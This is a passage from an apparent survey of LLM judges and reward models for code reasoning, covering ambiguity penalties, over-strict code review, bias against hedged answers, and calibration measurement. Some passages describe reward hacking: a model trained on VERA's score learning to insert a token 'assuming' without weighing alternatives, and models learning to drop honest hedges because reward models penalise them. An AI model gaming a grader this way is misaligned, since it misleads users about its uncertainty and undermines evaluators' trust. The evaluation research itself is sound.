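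SocREval can also make the same guess as the model. In another case, a function had to return a "list of silenced argument", with no explanation of "silenced". The model assumed that an argument is silenced if its value is `False`. SocREval's own answer relied on the same assumption, so it gave the reasoning 5 out of 5. In Python's standard argument parser, however, `False` may only mean that the user did not set an option. This resembles semantic collapse, except that here the program and the judge share the guess.

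Missed errors make up 77.4% of the disagreements involving ambiguity, but this does not show that evaluators favour overconfident reasoning over cautious reasoning that is equally wrong. Such errors account for 66% of all disagreements, so the share for ambiguity is only somewhat higher, and the composition of the data could explain the difference. Li and colleagues note that the code-writing tasks are underspecified more often than the others, and 73% of the traces for those tasks are incorrect. If an evaluator flipped a coin on these tasks, about 73% of its mistakes would be missed errors and 27% would be false alarms.

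The diagnoses are also less certain than the counts. Li and colleagues had people review a random sample of 65 cases, and the reviewers accepted GPT-5.2's diagnosis and labels in 61 of them (93.8%). But GPT-5.2 was asked which capability the evaluator lacked, so it had to name one even if the score was mostly noise. Reviewers may also accept a plausible explanation even if they would have given a different one themselves. The sample is also too small to check each of the five categories.

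Some of the failures are trivial. CaSE gave a correct analysis of a geometry program a score of 1 out of 3 because it marked two section headings as faulty steps, although it gave 16 of the 18 steps full marks. An evaluator that makes this error is unlikely to distinguish justified assumptions from unjustified ones.

### How VERA subtracts points for overconfidence

VERA (Verified Evaluation of Reasoning with Ambiguity-awareness) makes two calls to a language model, GPT-4o-mini in the experiments. The first call judges whether the reasoning is correct and can search the web to check technical claims. It returns a whole number $r$ from 1 to 10, which VERA converts to a score between 0 and 1:

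$$p = \frac{r-1}{9}.$$

The second call returns two numbers between 0 and 1. The ambiguity level $a$ is how underspecified the task is, and the handling quality $h$ is how well the reasoning deals with that. VERA calculates a penalty $\delta$ from them and adds it to the first score:

$$\delta = \begin{cases} a \cdot \min(2h-1,\,0) & \text{if } a \ge 0.4,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \text{score} = \max(p+\delta,\,0).$$

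There is no penalty when $h$ is 0.5 or more, because $2h-1$ is then not negative. Below 0.5, the penalty grows as the handling gets worse and as the task gets more ambiguous. Good handling never raises the score, so discussing ambiguity in a trace cannot offset a technical mistake.

The prompt contains a scale for each number. For $a$, a fully determined task gets 0, and a task that leaves open one or two details, such as what to return for empty input, gets 0.3 to 0.5. A task gets 0.6 to 0.8 if reasonable developers would make different design decisions, and 0.9 or more if any experienced developer would have to ask questions first. Li and colleagues also tell the model that values above 0.5 should be common for real tasks.

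The scale for $h$ closely matches the ways of responding to an open point described in the first section. The table applies the scale to the duplicates task, assuming an ambiguity level of 0.7.

| What the trace does | Handling quality $h$ | Penalty $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Names both readings and explains its choice, or gives a program for each | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0 |
| Mentions once that it assumes the first copy should stay | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0 |
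| Keeps the first copy without mentioning another reading | 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.42 to −0.14 |
| Presents keeping the first copy as the only correct approach | 0 to 0.1 | −0.70 to −0.56 |

The scale penalises an answer that guesses what the task means without saying so, whether or not the guess was right. A single unexplained "assuming" is enough to avoid the penalty, so a model trained to maximise this score might learn to add the word without considering any alternative.

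The penalty jumps at the 0.4 cutoff. With $h = 0.2$, a trace loses nothing if the model rates the ambiguity at 0.39 but loses 0.24 if it rates it at 0.40. Since "mildly ambiguous" covers values from 0.3 to 0.5, two equally sensible ratings of the same task can lead to quite different scores.

### A worked example that does not match the formula

For the R-options task, VERA's first call gave the reasoning 6 out of 10, so $p = 5/9 \approx 0.556$. The second call returned $a = 0.5$ and $h = 0.2$. The published formula then gives

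$$\delta = 0.5 \times (2 \times 0.2 - 1) = -0.30, \qquad \text{score} = 0.556 - 0.30 = 0.256.$$

But Li and colleagues report a score of 0.466, which implies a penalty of 0.09 instead of 0.30. Multiplying the penalty by 0.3 would give exactly this score, but the August 2026 version of the paper contains no such factor. A mistake in one of the inputs could also explain the difference, for example if $h$ was really 0.41.

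Both versions of the penalty give the same verdict on this trace. Without a penalty, its score of 0.556 would be above the midpoint and count as a missed error, but the penalty lowers it to either 0.466 or 0.256, both below the midpoint. The discrepancy matters more for the method as a whole. With the extra factor, the largest possible penalty would be 0.3, so even a completely misleading trace could keep most of its score. The printed formula would make the evaluator much harsher, and it is unclear which version produced the published results.

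Two of the other examples suggest that the penalty often does not affect the score. VERA gave the reasoning about "silenced" arguments 0.333, which is what an initial score of 4 out of 10 converts to without a penalty. The web-assisted check had apparently already detected that `False` does not mean "silenced". VERA judged this trace correctly, but probably not because it detected the ambiguity.

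In the other example, the entire description of a function called `parse_version` is "poor man's version comparison". In the reasoning, the function splits the text at each dot and turns the parts into whole numbers. This works for "2.10.1" but crashes on "2.0rc1", a common format for test releases, which the reasoning does not mention. VERA applied no penalty and gave the reasoning the maximum score of 1.000. Because the annotators labelled this trace correct, the benchmark counts the score as a success.

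### Does the penalty help?

VERA did better than every other method on all four datasets. The table shows each method's AUROC, which measures how well its scores separate correct traces from incorrect ones. The plain judge is GPT-4o-mini given a simple prompt asking for a score.

| Dataset | ReCEval | SocREval | CaSE | Plain judge | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval-RE | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
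| SWEbench-RE | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| ClassEval-RE | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| DebugBench-RE | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Most of the older methods score close to chance (0.5). VERA does better but still ranks 28% to 36% of correct-incorrect pairs in the wrong order.

Li and colleagues removed the penalty and the evidence checks in turn to see which part of VERA is responsible. They report the results as Somers' D, which equals $2 \cdot \text{AUROC} - 1$ here, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

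| Dataset | Full VERA | Without the penalty | Without evidence checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval-RE | 0.381 | 0.322 | 0.295 |
| SWEbench-RE | 0.280 | 0.257 | −0.038 |
| ClassEval-RE | 0.418 | 0.413 | 0.262 |
| DebugBench-RE | 0.435 | 0.418 | 0.344 |

On CoderEval-RE, removing the penalty lowers Somers' D by 0.06. In terms of AUROC, the full method orders about three more pairs in every hundred correctly. On the other datasets, the penalty adds less than 0.025 to Somers' D. Removing the evidence checks lowers Somers' D more than removing the penalty does on every dataset, and on SWEbench-RE it reduces VERA's performance to chance.

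Public solutions may have made the evidence checks easier than intended. The functions in CoderEval come from public projects, and the fixes for the SWE-bench issues are also public. A judge that searches the web could find the original code and compare the reasoning with it, which it could not do for a new task.

Such small differences are also hard to distinguish from chance. For $m$ correct traces, $n$ incorrect ones and an AUROC of $A$, a common approximation of the standard error is

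$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

SWEbench-RE has only 21 correct traces. With $m = 21$, $n = 90$ and $A = 0.64$, the standard error is about 0.07, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.78. The penalty changes the AUROC by 0.011 on this dataset and by 0.030 on CoderEval-RE, where the standard error is about 0.04. These standard errors overstate the uncertainty in the difference between the two versions of VERA, because both versions score the same traces and share many of the random errors. Even so, only the CoderEval-RE change is large enough to be of much interest.

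Li and colleagues also chose the 0.4 cutoff because it gave the best average performance on these same four datasets. This slightly favours the full method over the version without a penalty, which has no cutoff to adjust.

More importantly, the penalty may not measure overconfidence at all. Li and colleagues did not compare the values of $a$ and $h$ with human ratings of ambiguity, and a model's ratings may be unreliable. When Yang and colleagues asked models directly whether tasks were ambiguous, Claude 3.5 flagged about 94% of the clear ones as ambiguous. VERA's prompt encourages similar behaviour by describing high ambiguity as common and stating that most traces will score low on handling.

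If the model gave every task an ambiguity level of 0.6 and every trace a handling quality of 0.3, each trace would lose 0.24. Apart from ties at zero, the order of the scores would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. Removing the penalty may therefore have had little effect because the model could not tell good handling from bad, or because the traces hardly differed in how they handled ambiguity. In the second case, even a perfect judge could not have improved the ranking much.

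Even the improvement on CoderEval-RE has a simpler possible explanation. A program is more likely to fail its hidden tests if the description leaves out what the tests require. If the model rates such tasks as more ambiguous, subtracting points from them will make the scores more accurate, however the reasoning handles its assumptions. The penalty would then predict failure from the task's difficulty. We could check this by giving every trace the same value of $h$. If the improvement remained, judging how well the reasoning handled the ambiguity would not have contributed to it.

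A better experiment would use tasks whose possible interpretations are already known, like those in Orchid. For each task, researchers could write two traces that use the same interpretation and lead to the same program, with only one mentioning the alternative. Any difference in their scores would then come from how the traces handled the ambiguity. Researchers would also need similar pairs of traces for clear tasks, to check whether the judge favours cautious wording in general or, as the next section discusses, penalises it.

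### Would stronger judges or a debate do better?

VERA's judge was a small model, and a stronger one might rate ambiguity more accurately. But model size isn't the whole explanation, because SocREval and CaSE used the larger GPT-4 and did worse.

Having several models argue about a trace has not solved the problem either. Zhang and colleagues had one model defend the reasoning, a second attack it and a third decide. On CoderEval, this raised the share of DeepSeek-R1's faulty traces detected from 8.75% to 42.5%. The published precision of 12.5% cannot be precision in the usual sense, because detecting 42.5% of the 160 faulty traces means 68 correct detections, which would require 544 flagged traces at that precision, and there were only 230 traces in total. Li and colleagues adapted the debate method to give scores and ran it with GPT-4o-mini. The adapted method had an AUROC of 0.48 on CoderEval-RE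 and 0.46 on SWEbench-RE, no better than guessing.

### Judges also reject correct code

The evaluators in CodeRQ-Bench were mostly too lenient. Judges that check finished code against its description are often too strict, so making judges stricter would not solve the problem.

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models the descriptions and reference solutions of more than 700 problems from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a small set of classic algorithms). They asked whether each program met its requirement. All the programs were correct, so the answer should always have been yes. GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the HumanEval solutions when it gave only a verdict, 22.0% when it also had to explain its verdict, and 11.0% when it had to explain and fix any problem it found.

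A judge that accepts every program would get a perfect result in this test, so Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, added a faulty version of each program and tested five models. In each table cell, the first figure is for the prompt that asks only for a verdict, and the second is for the prompt that also asks for an explanation and a fix.

| Model | Correct HumanEval programs rejected | Faulty HumanEval programs accepted | Correct MBPP programs rejected |
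|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 73.2% | 2.4% / 0.0% | 35.9% / 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 36.0% | 2.4% / 0.6% | 58.5% / 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 34.1% | 8.5% / 5.5% | 34.7% / 39.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 48.8% | 6.7% / 4.9% | 60.9% / 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 84.1% | 17.1% / 6.1% | 74.7% / 88.2% |

Asking for an explanation and a fix made every model reject more correct programs in these two collections, though it also helped them catch a few more faulty ones. On MBPP, GPT-4o wrongly accepted 19 faulty programs when it gave only a verdict. With the longer prompt, it accepted almost none, but it rejected 451 correct programs, up from 184.

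The rates are not very stable. When asked for only a verdict, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs in the 2025 experiment and 26.2% in the 2026 one. Asking judges to add only an explanation to their verdict did not always make them stricter. With an explanation, Mistral accepted more faulty HumanEval programs (14.6% instead of 6.7%) and rejected fewer correct ones (31.1% instead of 35.9%).

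Half of the programs in this experiment were faulty. In practice, most of the code a judge evaluates may be correct, which would make its rejections less reliable. If 90% of programs were correct and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made errors at the same rates as on HumanEval when it gave only a verdict, about 71% of the programs it rejected would be correct.

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 wrong rejections. In almost half (48.2%), the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would trigger it. In 14.1%, it added a requirement that was not in the description, and in 11.7% it misread the description. In another 13.2%, it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as using "less than" instead of "less than or equal to".

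A judge that adds a requirement to an underspecified task is itself overconfident, because it fills a gap in the description with its own assumption and rejects a program that fills the gap differently. For the duplicates task, such a judge might decide that every copy of a repeated number must be removed and reject a program that keeps the first copy. If it were grading a reasoning trace, it would mark down the trace for choosing the other reading, whether or not the choice was explicit in the trace.

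Some of these rejections may be reasonable, because Jin and Chen assume that the descriptions are precise. MBPP descriptions are often a single sentence, and the first three models in the table rejected more correct programs there than in HumanEval. In the MBPP task from the third section, the tests require the "maximum value" in a mixed list to be the largest integer. A judge that expected 4.5 instead of 3 would reject the reference solution, and many programmers would agree with the judge.

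Similar mistakes occur with code from real projects. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), eight models judged functions from CoderEval. In 19% of the wrong rejections that the researchers examined by hand, the judge had misunderstood the code. In others, it based its rejection on parts of the standard Java library that it could not see in the code, or on qualities other than correctness. In a few cases the judge was right and the tests had passed a faulty program. In 37% of the faulty programs that judges accepted, the judge had missed wrong behaviour, such as the lack of a check that the description explicitly required.

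Changing the prompt can reduce wrong rejections. In their 2025 experiments, Jin and Chen had models describe what the code was required to do, describe separately what it did, and compare the two point by point. GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of the correct HumanEval programs with this prompt, up from 52.4%. Acceptance rose in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, stayed the same in one and fell in one. But all the programs in this test were correct, so we do not know whether the judges became more accurate or only more lenient.

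In the 2026 study, Jin and Chen proposed running the code as a further check. When a judge rejects a program and suggests a fix, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests based on the description. If the original passes, the objection was probably unfounded. For an underspecified task, the comparison could also reveal a choice that the user still needs to make, since both versions may fit the description but return different outputs, such as [1, 3, 5] and [1, 2, 3, 4, 5].

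## Do judges and reward models mark down answers that express uncertainty?

VERA lowers the score of reasoning that hides a guess, but a judge can also wrongly mark an answer down for admitting to one. To test for this, researchers keep the content of an answer fixed and change only how confident it sounds. For example, "The function should keep the first copy" becomes "I am certain that the function should keep the first copy" or "I'm not sure, but the function should keep the first copy". A judge that only has to decide whether the answer is correct should give all three versions the same verdict.

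Judges from 2024 often failed this test. The strongest recent judges seem to do much better, but reward models, which are used to train other models, can still penalise hedging heavily.

### The early result

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a benchmark called EMBER. GPT-4o added phrases of certainty or uncertainty to existing answers, using the 20 of each that language models use most often, and people checked the results. One part of EMBER has 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 or Microsoft's New Bing. The judge sees the question, a reference answer and the answer to grade. The other part has 823 instructions, each with a correct and an incorrect response, and the judge must choose the correct one.

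The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's correct answers to the factual questions, and how often it chose the correct response to an instruction.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted: plain / certain / unsure | Correct response chosen: both plain / only correct one hedged / only wrong one hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% / 90.1% / 47.8% | 77.0% / 46.8% / 94.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% / 94.4% / 91.8% | 88.5% / 72.0% / 95.5% |
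| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% / 77.9% / 77.4% | 77.3% / 58.0% / 90.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% / 86.5% / 88.5% | 92.9% / 86.3% / 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% / 91.2% / 73.7% | 93.3% / 88.3% / 96.2% |

For the factual questions, the judges had the reference answer, so they did not need the answerer's confidence to decide. Even so, GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct answers fell by 19 percentage points when they were hedged, and Llama 3 8B rejected more than half of the hedged correct answers. Hedging also made both judges correctly reject more wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo, the exception, accepted slightly more hedged answers than plain ones. The size of the effect varied, since GPT-4o's acceptance rate for New Bing's correct answers fell by only 6.6 points.

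The judges tended to mark down expressions of certainty as well as uncertainty. When only the correct response to an instruction claimed to be certain, GPT-4o chose it 90.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% when neither response expressed certainty or uncertainty. Most of the judges favored plain statements over both, but penalized hedges more than claims of certainty.

The wording barely changed how accurately people graded. Nine annotators graded 100 of the factual answers, with three assigned to each version, and their accuracy was 87.3% for the plain and certain versions and 87.0% for the hedged one. A sample of 100 could miss a drop of a few points, but it would probably have revealed one as large as GPT-4o's, whose accuracy fell by about 15 points across all of GPT-4's answers, right and wrong.

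Such a bias can reverse which of two models a judge prefers. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model won 58.6% of comparisons against a weaker one. After Lee and colleagues added hedges to the stronger model's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

### Newer judges

The closest repetition on later models is *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They took pairs of responses that people had ranked and had a model make the worse response more assertive and the better one less so. After these edits, 35.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's originally correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 11.6% for DeepSeek-R1, 10.3% for o4-mini and 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models trained specifically as judges did not necessarily do better, and one, Prometheus 7B, switched to the wrong response in 68.4% of cases.

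Some of these switches are probably noise, because a judge that is unsure about a pair may change its verdict after any rewrite. The measure counts only changes for the worse, but changes went both ways. Across all twelve biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. On the other hand, Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the rewritten pairs and dropped those where it no longer agreed with the human ranking. This removed pairs whose meaning had changed, but also any pair where the assertive wording had misled Gemini, so the remaining pairs may be easier than average.

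In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested judges from 2025 and 2026 on 500 factual questions. The wrong answer used phrases such as "It is definitively established that", while the right one used hedges such as "It is possible that". Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Made-up citations misled the same judges far more, and Gemma then chose the right answer only 51.0% of the time.

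Yin and colleagues do not report the judges' accuracy on the same questions with neutral wording, so we can't tell how many of the remaining errors the wording caused. Warning the judge about confident phrasing raised the accuracy of both weaker models to about 96%, which suggests that wording caused some of them. But the wrong answer was always the assertive one, so a judge that responded to the warning by always choosing the hedged answer would also have scored better.

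### How reward models treat a hedge

A reward model is trained on people's preferences to give each answer a single score. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning to train another model to write answers that score highly. If the reward model gives lower scores to answers that express uncertainty, the other model may learn to stop expressing it.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured this in five reward models: three from the Skywork series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and an older one based on DeBERTa. They used multiple-choice questions from four collections covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer appeared in a direct version, "The answer is X", and in a hedged one that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". If $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one and $U$ the added uncertainty,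 they argue that a reward model able to do the task should give scores in this order:

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I).$$

A reward model may therefore prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged correct one. But it should still score the hedged correct answer above a wrong one, and a wrong answer that admits doubt above one that does not.

None of the five models reliably followed this order. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, the models chose the correct answer 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, than when both were direct. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa, which was close to chance anyway, to 30.6 points for the smallest Skywork model. The models also usually preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged version of the same answer, except for the AllenAI model on one of the four collections.

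The same Skywork models did much better in Zhou and colleagues' test, where the two 8B versions switched to the wrong response in 6% to 7% of cases. Besides the filtering, response length may explain part of the difference, because the hedge makes up a large part of the text in Fein and colleagues' one-sentence answers.

### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias without retraining the models. A reward model turns each text into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and calculates the score from that list. They recorded the hidden states for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, using between 500 and 1,172 questions from each collection. Subtracting the average direct state $\bar h_{\text{direct}}$ from the average hedged state $\bar h_{\text{hedged}}$ gives the direction in which a hedge moves the hidden state:

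$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{hedged}} - \bar h_{\text{direct}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{hedged}} - \bar h_{\text{direct}} \rVert}.$$

For every new answer, they remove the part of the hidden state $h$ that lies along this direction before the model calculates the score:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

For example, if a hidden state had only two numbers, with $p = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, then $p \cdot h = 2$ and $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $p$.

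If the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, this makes the average scores of the hedged and direct versions exactly equal on the questions used to find $p$. The model may still score the hedged version higher in some pairs and the direct version higher in others.

The table shows what changed. Each cell gives the percentage before and after the edit, averaged over the four collections.

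| Reward model | Prefers a wrong answer with a hedge to the same answer without | Prefers a hedged correct answer to a direct wrong one | Prefers the direct version of a correct answer, on questions it ranks correctly | The same, on questions it ranks wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | 5 / 60 | 46 / 72 | 98 / 65 | 94 / 39 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 13 / 64 | 53 / 74 | 97 / 68 | 92 / 48 |
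| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 5 / 60 | 28 / 60 | 99 / 63 | 91 / 39 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 26 / 70 | 52 / 75 | 95 / 72 | 74 / 33 |
| DeBERTa | 34 / 46 | 40 / 49 | 70 / 59 | 54 / 40 |

Before the edit, the three Skywork models preferred the direct version of a correct answer more than 90% of the time, whether or not they could answer the question themselves. Afterwards, they usually preferred the direct version only on questions they ranked correctly. The average accuracy loss from hedging fell from 22.6 points to about zero. The models apparently already represented some information about when a hedge was appropriate, but a general bias against hedging had masked it.

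The edit left average accuracy unchanged at 70.1% on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models. When the original and edited models chose different responses on this test, GPT-5.1 rated the edited models' choices as expressing more uncertainty. This shows that the edit also works on ordinary text, but not that those choices were more accurate or hedged more appropriately.

Fein and colleagues ran a second experiment, adapted from work by Leng and colleagues, in which they added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answers and recorded which label each reward model preferred. They then used a rank correlation (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) to measure how closely this preference matched whether the model ranked the question correctly. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation for Skywork Qwen 8B from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork Llama 8B, it lowered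 the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing only half of the component left it at 0.35. In models that already used the labels sensibly, removing the whole component therefore removed useful information along with the bias.

Fein and colleagues did not train a model with the edited rewards, so we do not know whether such a model would learn to hedge at the right times.

### When is a penalty for hedging justified?

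Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it hedges on 15 of its 20 wrong answers and 10 of its 80 right ones, its direct answers are right 93% of the time and its hedged answers 40% of the time. A user then knows which answers to check. If it instead hedges on 25 answers at random, both groups are right about 80% of the time, and the hedges only make the answers longer. A judge could reasonably mark down these random hedges for style, but it should not mark a correct answer wrong because of them.

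The hedges in EMBER are of this second kind, because Lee and colleagues added them to right and wrong answers alike. The experiment can show that a judge confuses wording with correctness, but not that the judge would treat informative hedges unfairly, because EMBER contains none.

A penalty on hedged correct answers can even be part of a sensible reward, as long as hedged wrong answers get some credit. Give a direct correct answer 1 point, a direct wrong answer 0, a hedged correct answer $a$ and a hedged wrong answer $b$. If the answerer's chance of being right is $q$, a direct answer earns $q$ points on average and a hedged one earns $qa + (1-q)b$. For $a$ below 1 and $b$ above 0, hedging earns more when

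$$q < \frac{b}{1-a+b}.$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.4$, a model should hedge whenever its chance of being right is below two thirds. If $b$ is 0 or negative, hedging never raises the expected score, even when the model is guessing. The unedited Skywork models mostly scored both right and wrong answers lower when they were hedged, so a model trained on their scores would have little incentive to hedge.

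A fair test of hedging therefore requires an estimate of $q$. For a factual question, researchers could ask the answering model the same question many times and count how often it is right. A good judge of honesty should then favour the direct version when the model is right 95% of the time and the hedged version when it is right 30% of the time. None of the experiments above does this. Fein and colleagues come closest by separating questions whose answers the reward model ranks correctly from the rest, but that model may be more or less accurate on a question than the model that wrote the answer.

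Repeated sampling would not be enough to estimate a model's chance of being right on underspecified code. In the duplicates task, for example, all of a model's programs may keep the first copy of each number. Hidden tests would then put its success rate at 0% or 100%, according to which reading they were written for. Its real chance of being right depends on what share of users intend each reading.

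The content of a hedge also matters. Unlike a stated assumption, "I'm not sure, but here is the function" gives a user nothing to act on. Deleting a hedge can also change what an answer claims. "The function works for lists without repeats" is a weaker claim than "the function works", and the evidence may support only the weaker one. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) therefore classes removing a hedge that the evidence requires as a change in claim strength, while reordering clauses or padding a sentence should not matter. A judge that ignored all hedges would do well on EMBER but would miss an unsupported claim.

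### Do judges know when they are unsure?

Judges can also be unsure of their decisions, and they could report how sure they are. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) had nine models attempt 178 real requests from users of a scientific assistant. The requests were often underspecified and had no reference answers. Each of three judge models scored all 1,602 attempts and gave its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

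Average confidence was 0.83 for Qwen3.8 Max, 0.86 for Grok 4.5, and 0.92 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges reported a confidence below 0.7 in 72 of their 4,806 assessments (1.5%). Yet they disagreed on 560 attempts (35%) about whether the scientist who sent the request would be satisfied without any follow-up.

The three judges disagreed on each of these 560 attempts, so at least one was wrong each time and their accuracy on them was at most two thirds. Even if all 72 low-confidence assessments were of these attempts, the judges would have reported a confidence of 0.7 or more in about 96% of the 1,680 assessments. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to which attempts were disputed. No person checked the verdicts, so the judges' confidence might still match their accuracy over all attempts. The stated confidence also referred to the whole assessment, not just the question about satisfaction.

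The most confident judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also outvoted most often, in 336 of the 560 cases. Judges do report overconfidence when asked to look for it, but they often disagree about where it occurs. At least one of the three judges marked 54.4% of attempts for "overclaiming", but all three marked only 12.9%.

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) estimate a judge's confidence from its hidden state instead of asking the judge to state it. The judge reasons about two responses and chooses one. A probe, which is a simple linear formula, then uses the hidden state at the last word to predict whether the choice is right. Radharapu and colleagues fit the formula on thousands of verdicts with known answers and leave the judge unchanged.

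The table shows the mean expected calibration error (ECE) of six Llama and Qwen judges. ECE is the average gap between a judge's confidence and its accuracy. The sampling method runs the judge ten times and uses the share of runs that gave the most common verdict as the judge's confidence.

| Test | Stated confidence | Ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 0.134 | 0.165 | 0.042 |
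| PPE, human preference | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.066 |
| JudgeBench | 0.162 | 0.190 | 0.085 |
| RewardBench | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.129 |

The gap for correctness fell by about two thirds on new examples from PPE, the collection used to fit the probes, and by almost half on JudgeBench, which the probes had not seen. On RewardBench, the probes did worse than asking the judge. Judges are right more often on this easier test, and the probes remained too cautious. Radharapu and colleagues regard such caution as useful where mistakes have serious consequences, but it also means a probe may need new labelled examples when task difficulty changes.

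The probes were only slightly better than stated confidence at identifying wrong verdicts (average AUROC of 0.62 versus 0.60 on JudgeBench). Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from lowering inflated confidence to a realistic level, not from better identifying wrong verdicts. Probes also require access to the judge's hidden states, so outside users can't apply them to closed models.

Even a well-calibrated judge can be swayed by wording. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The researchers did not test hedging. Most of the other irrelevant cues they tried mainly changed verdicts that the model had been unsure of, so a reliable confidence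 score could help users find the verdicts that a change of wording might reverse.

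## How is the calibration of stated certainty measured?

Whether a hedge is justified depends on how often the answers that carry it are wrong. To measure this, researchers need a number for the model's confidence in each answer and a verdict on whether the answer is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most benchmarks already supply both, yet developers rarely publish how the two compare. They checked the technical reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration score in any of them.

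### Four ways to obtain a confidence score

The simplest way is to ask the model for a number. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ends each four-choice question by asking for a whole number from 0 to 100, and explains that 100 means complete certainty and 25 means a random guess. This works with any model, including those available to outsiders only through an online service. But the model generates the number the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the number may depend partly on how the prompt is worded.

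Models also express confidence in words such as "probably", which is what users mostly see. Researchers have to convert these words into numbers, and some make this easier by offering a fixed list of labels. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) use seven labels from "very low" to "very high" and space them evenly between 0 and 1, so "somewhat high" counts as 0.67.

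A third source is the model's token probabilities. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.59, and ten have 0.35, so long answers look less certain than short ones. Taking the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens, corrects for this and gives 0.9 in both cases. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "1849" and "in the year 1849", also have separate probabilities. P(True) avoids both problems by showing the model an answer, asking whether it is correct, and using the probability of the token "true".

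The fourth method samples the model repeatedly, as with the judges in the previous section, and takes the share of samples that give the most common answer as the confidence. Like behavioural clustering, it cannot detect an interpretation that the model never uses.

The four methods can give different results. A model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated numbers, or the reverse, so a calibration result applies only to the method that produced it.

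### Perfect calibration, ECE and the Brier score

Let $C$ be the confidence a model gives and let $Z$ be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $c$ that it uses,

$$\Pr(Z = 1 \mid C = c) = c.$$

Calibration is a property of groups of answers, such as all those given with 80% confidence, so no single answer can show that a model is miscalibrated.

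If a program follows the reading of an underspecified task that 60% of users intend, the model should state a confidence of 0.6, however well it can program. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish this uncertainty, which comes from the question, from uncertainty due to missing knowledge. They call the first kind irreducible and recommend that the model abstain. In a programming task, however, the user can usually remove it by answering a clarifying question. Calibration scores do not separate the two kinds, so a user who sees a low confidence cannot tell whether to clarify the request or check the code.

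The expected calibration error (ECE) estimates how far a model is from perfect calibration. Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. For each bin $b$, they compare the share of correct answers with the average confidence and weight the gap by the number of answers $n_b$:

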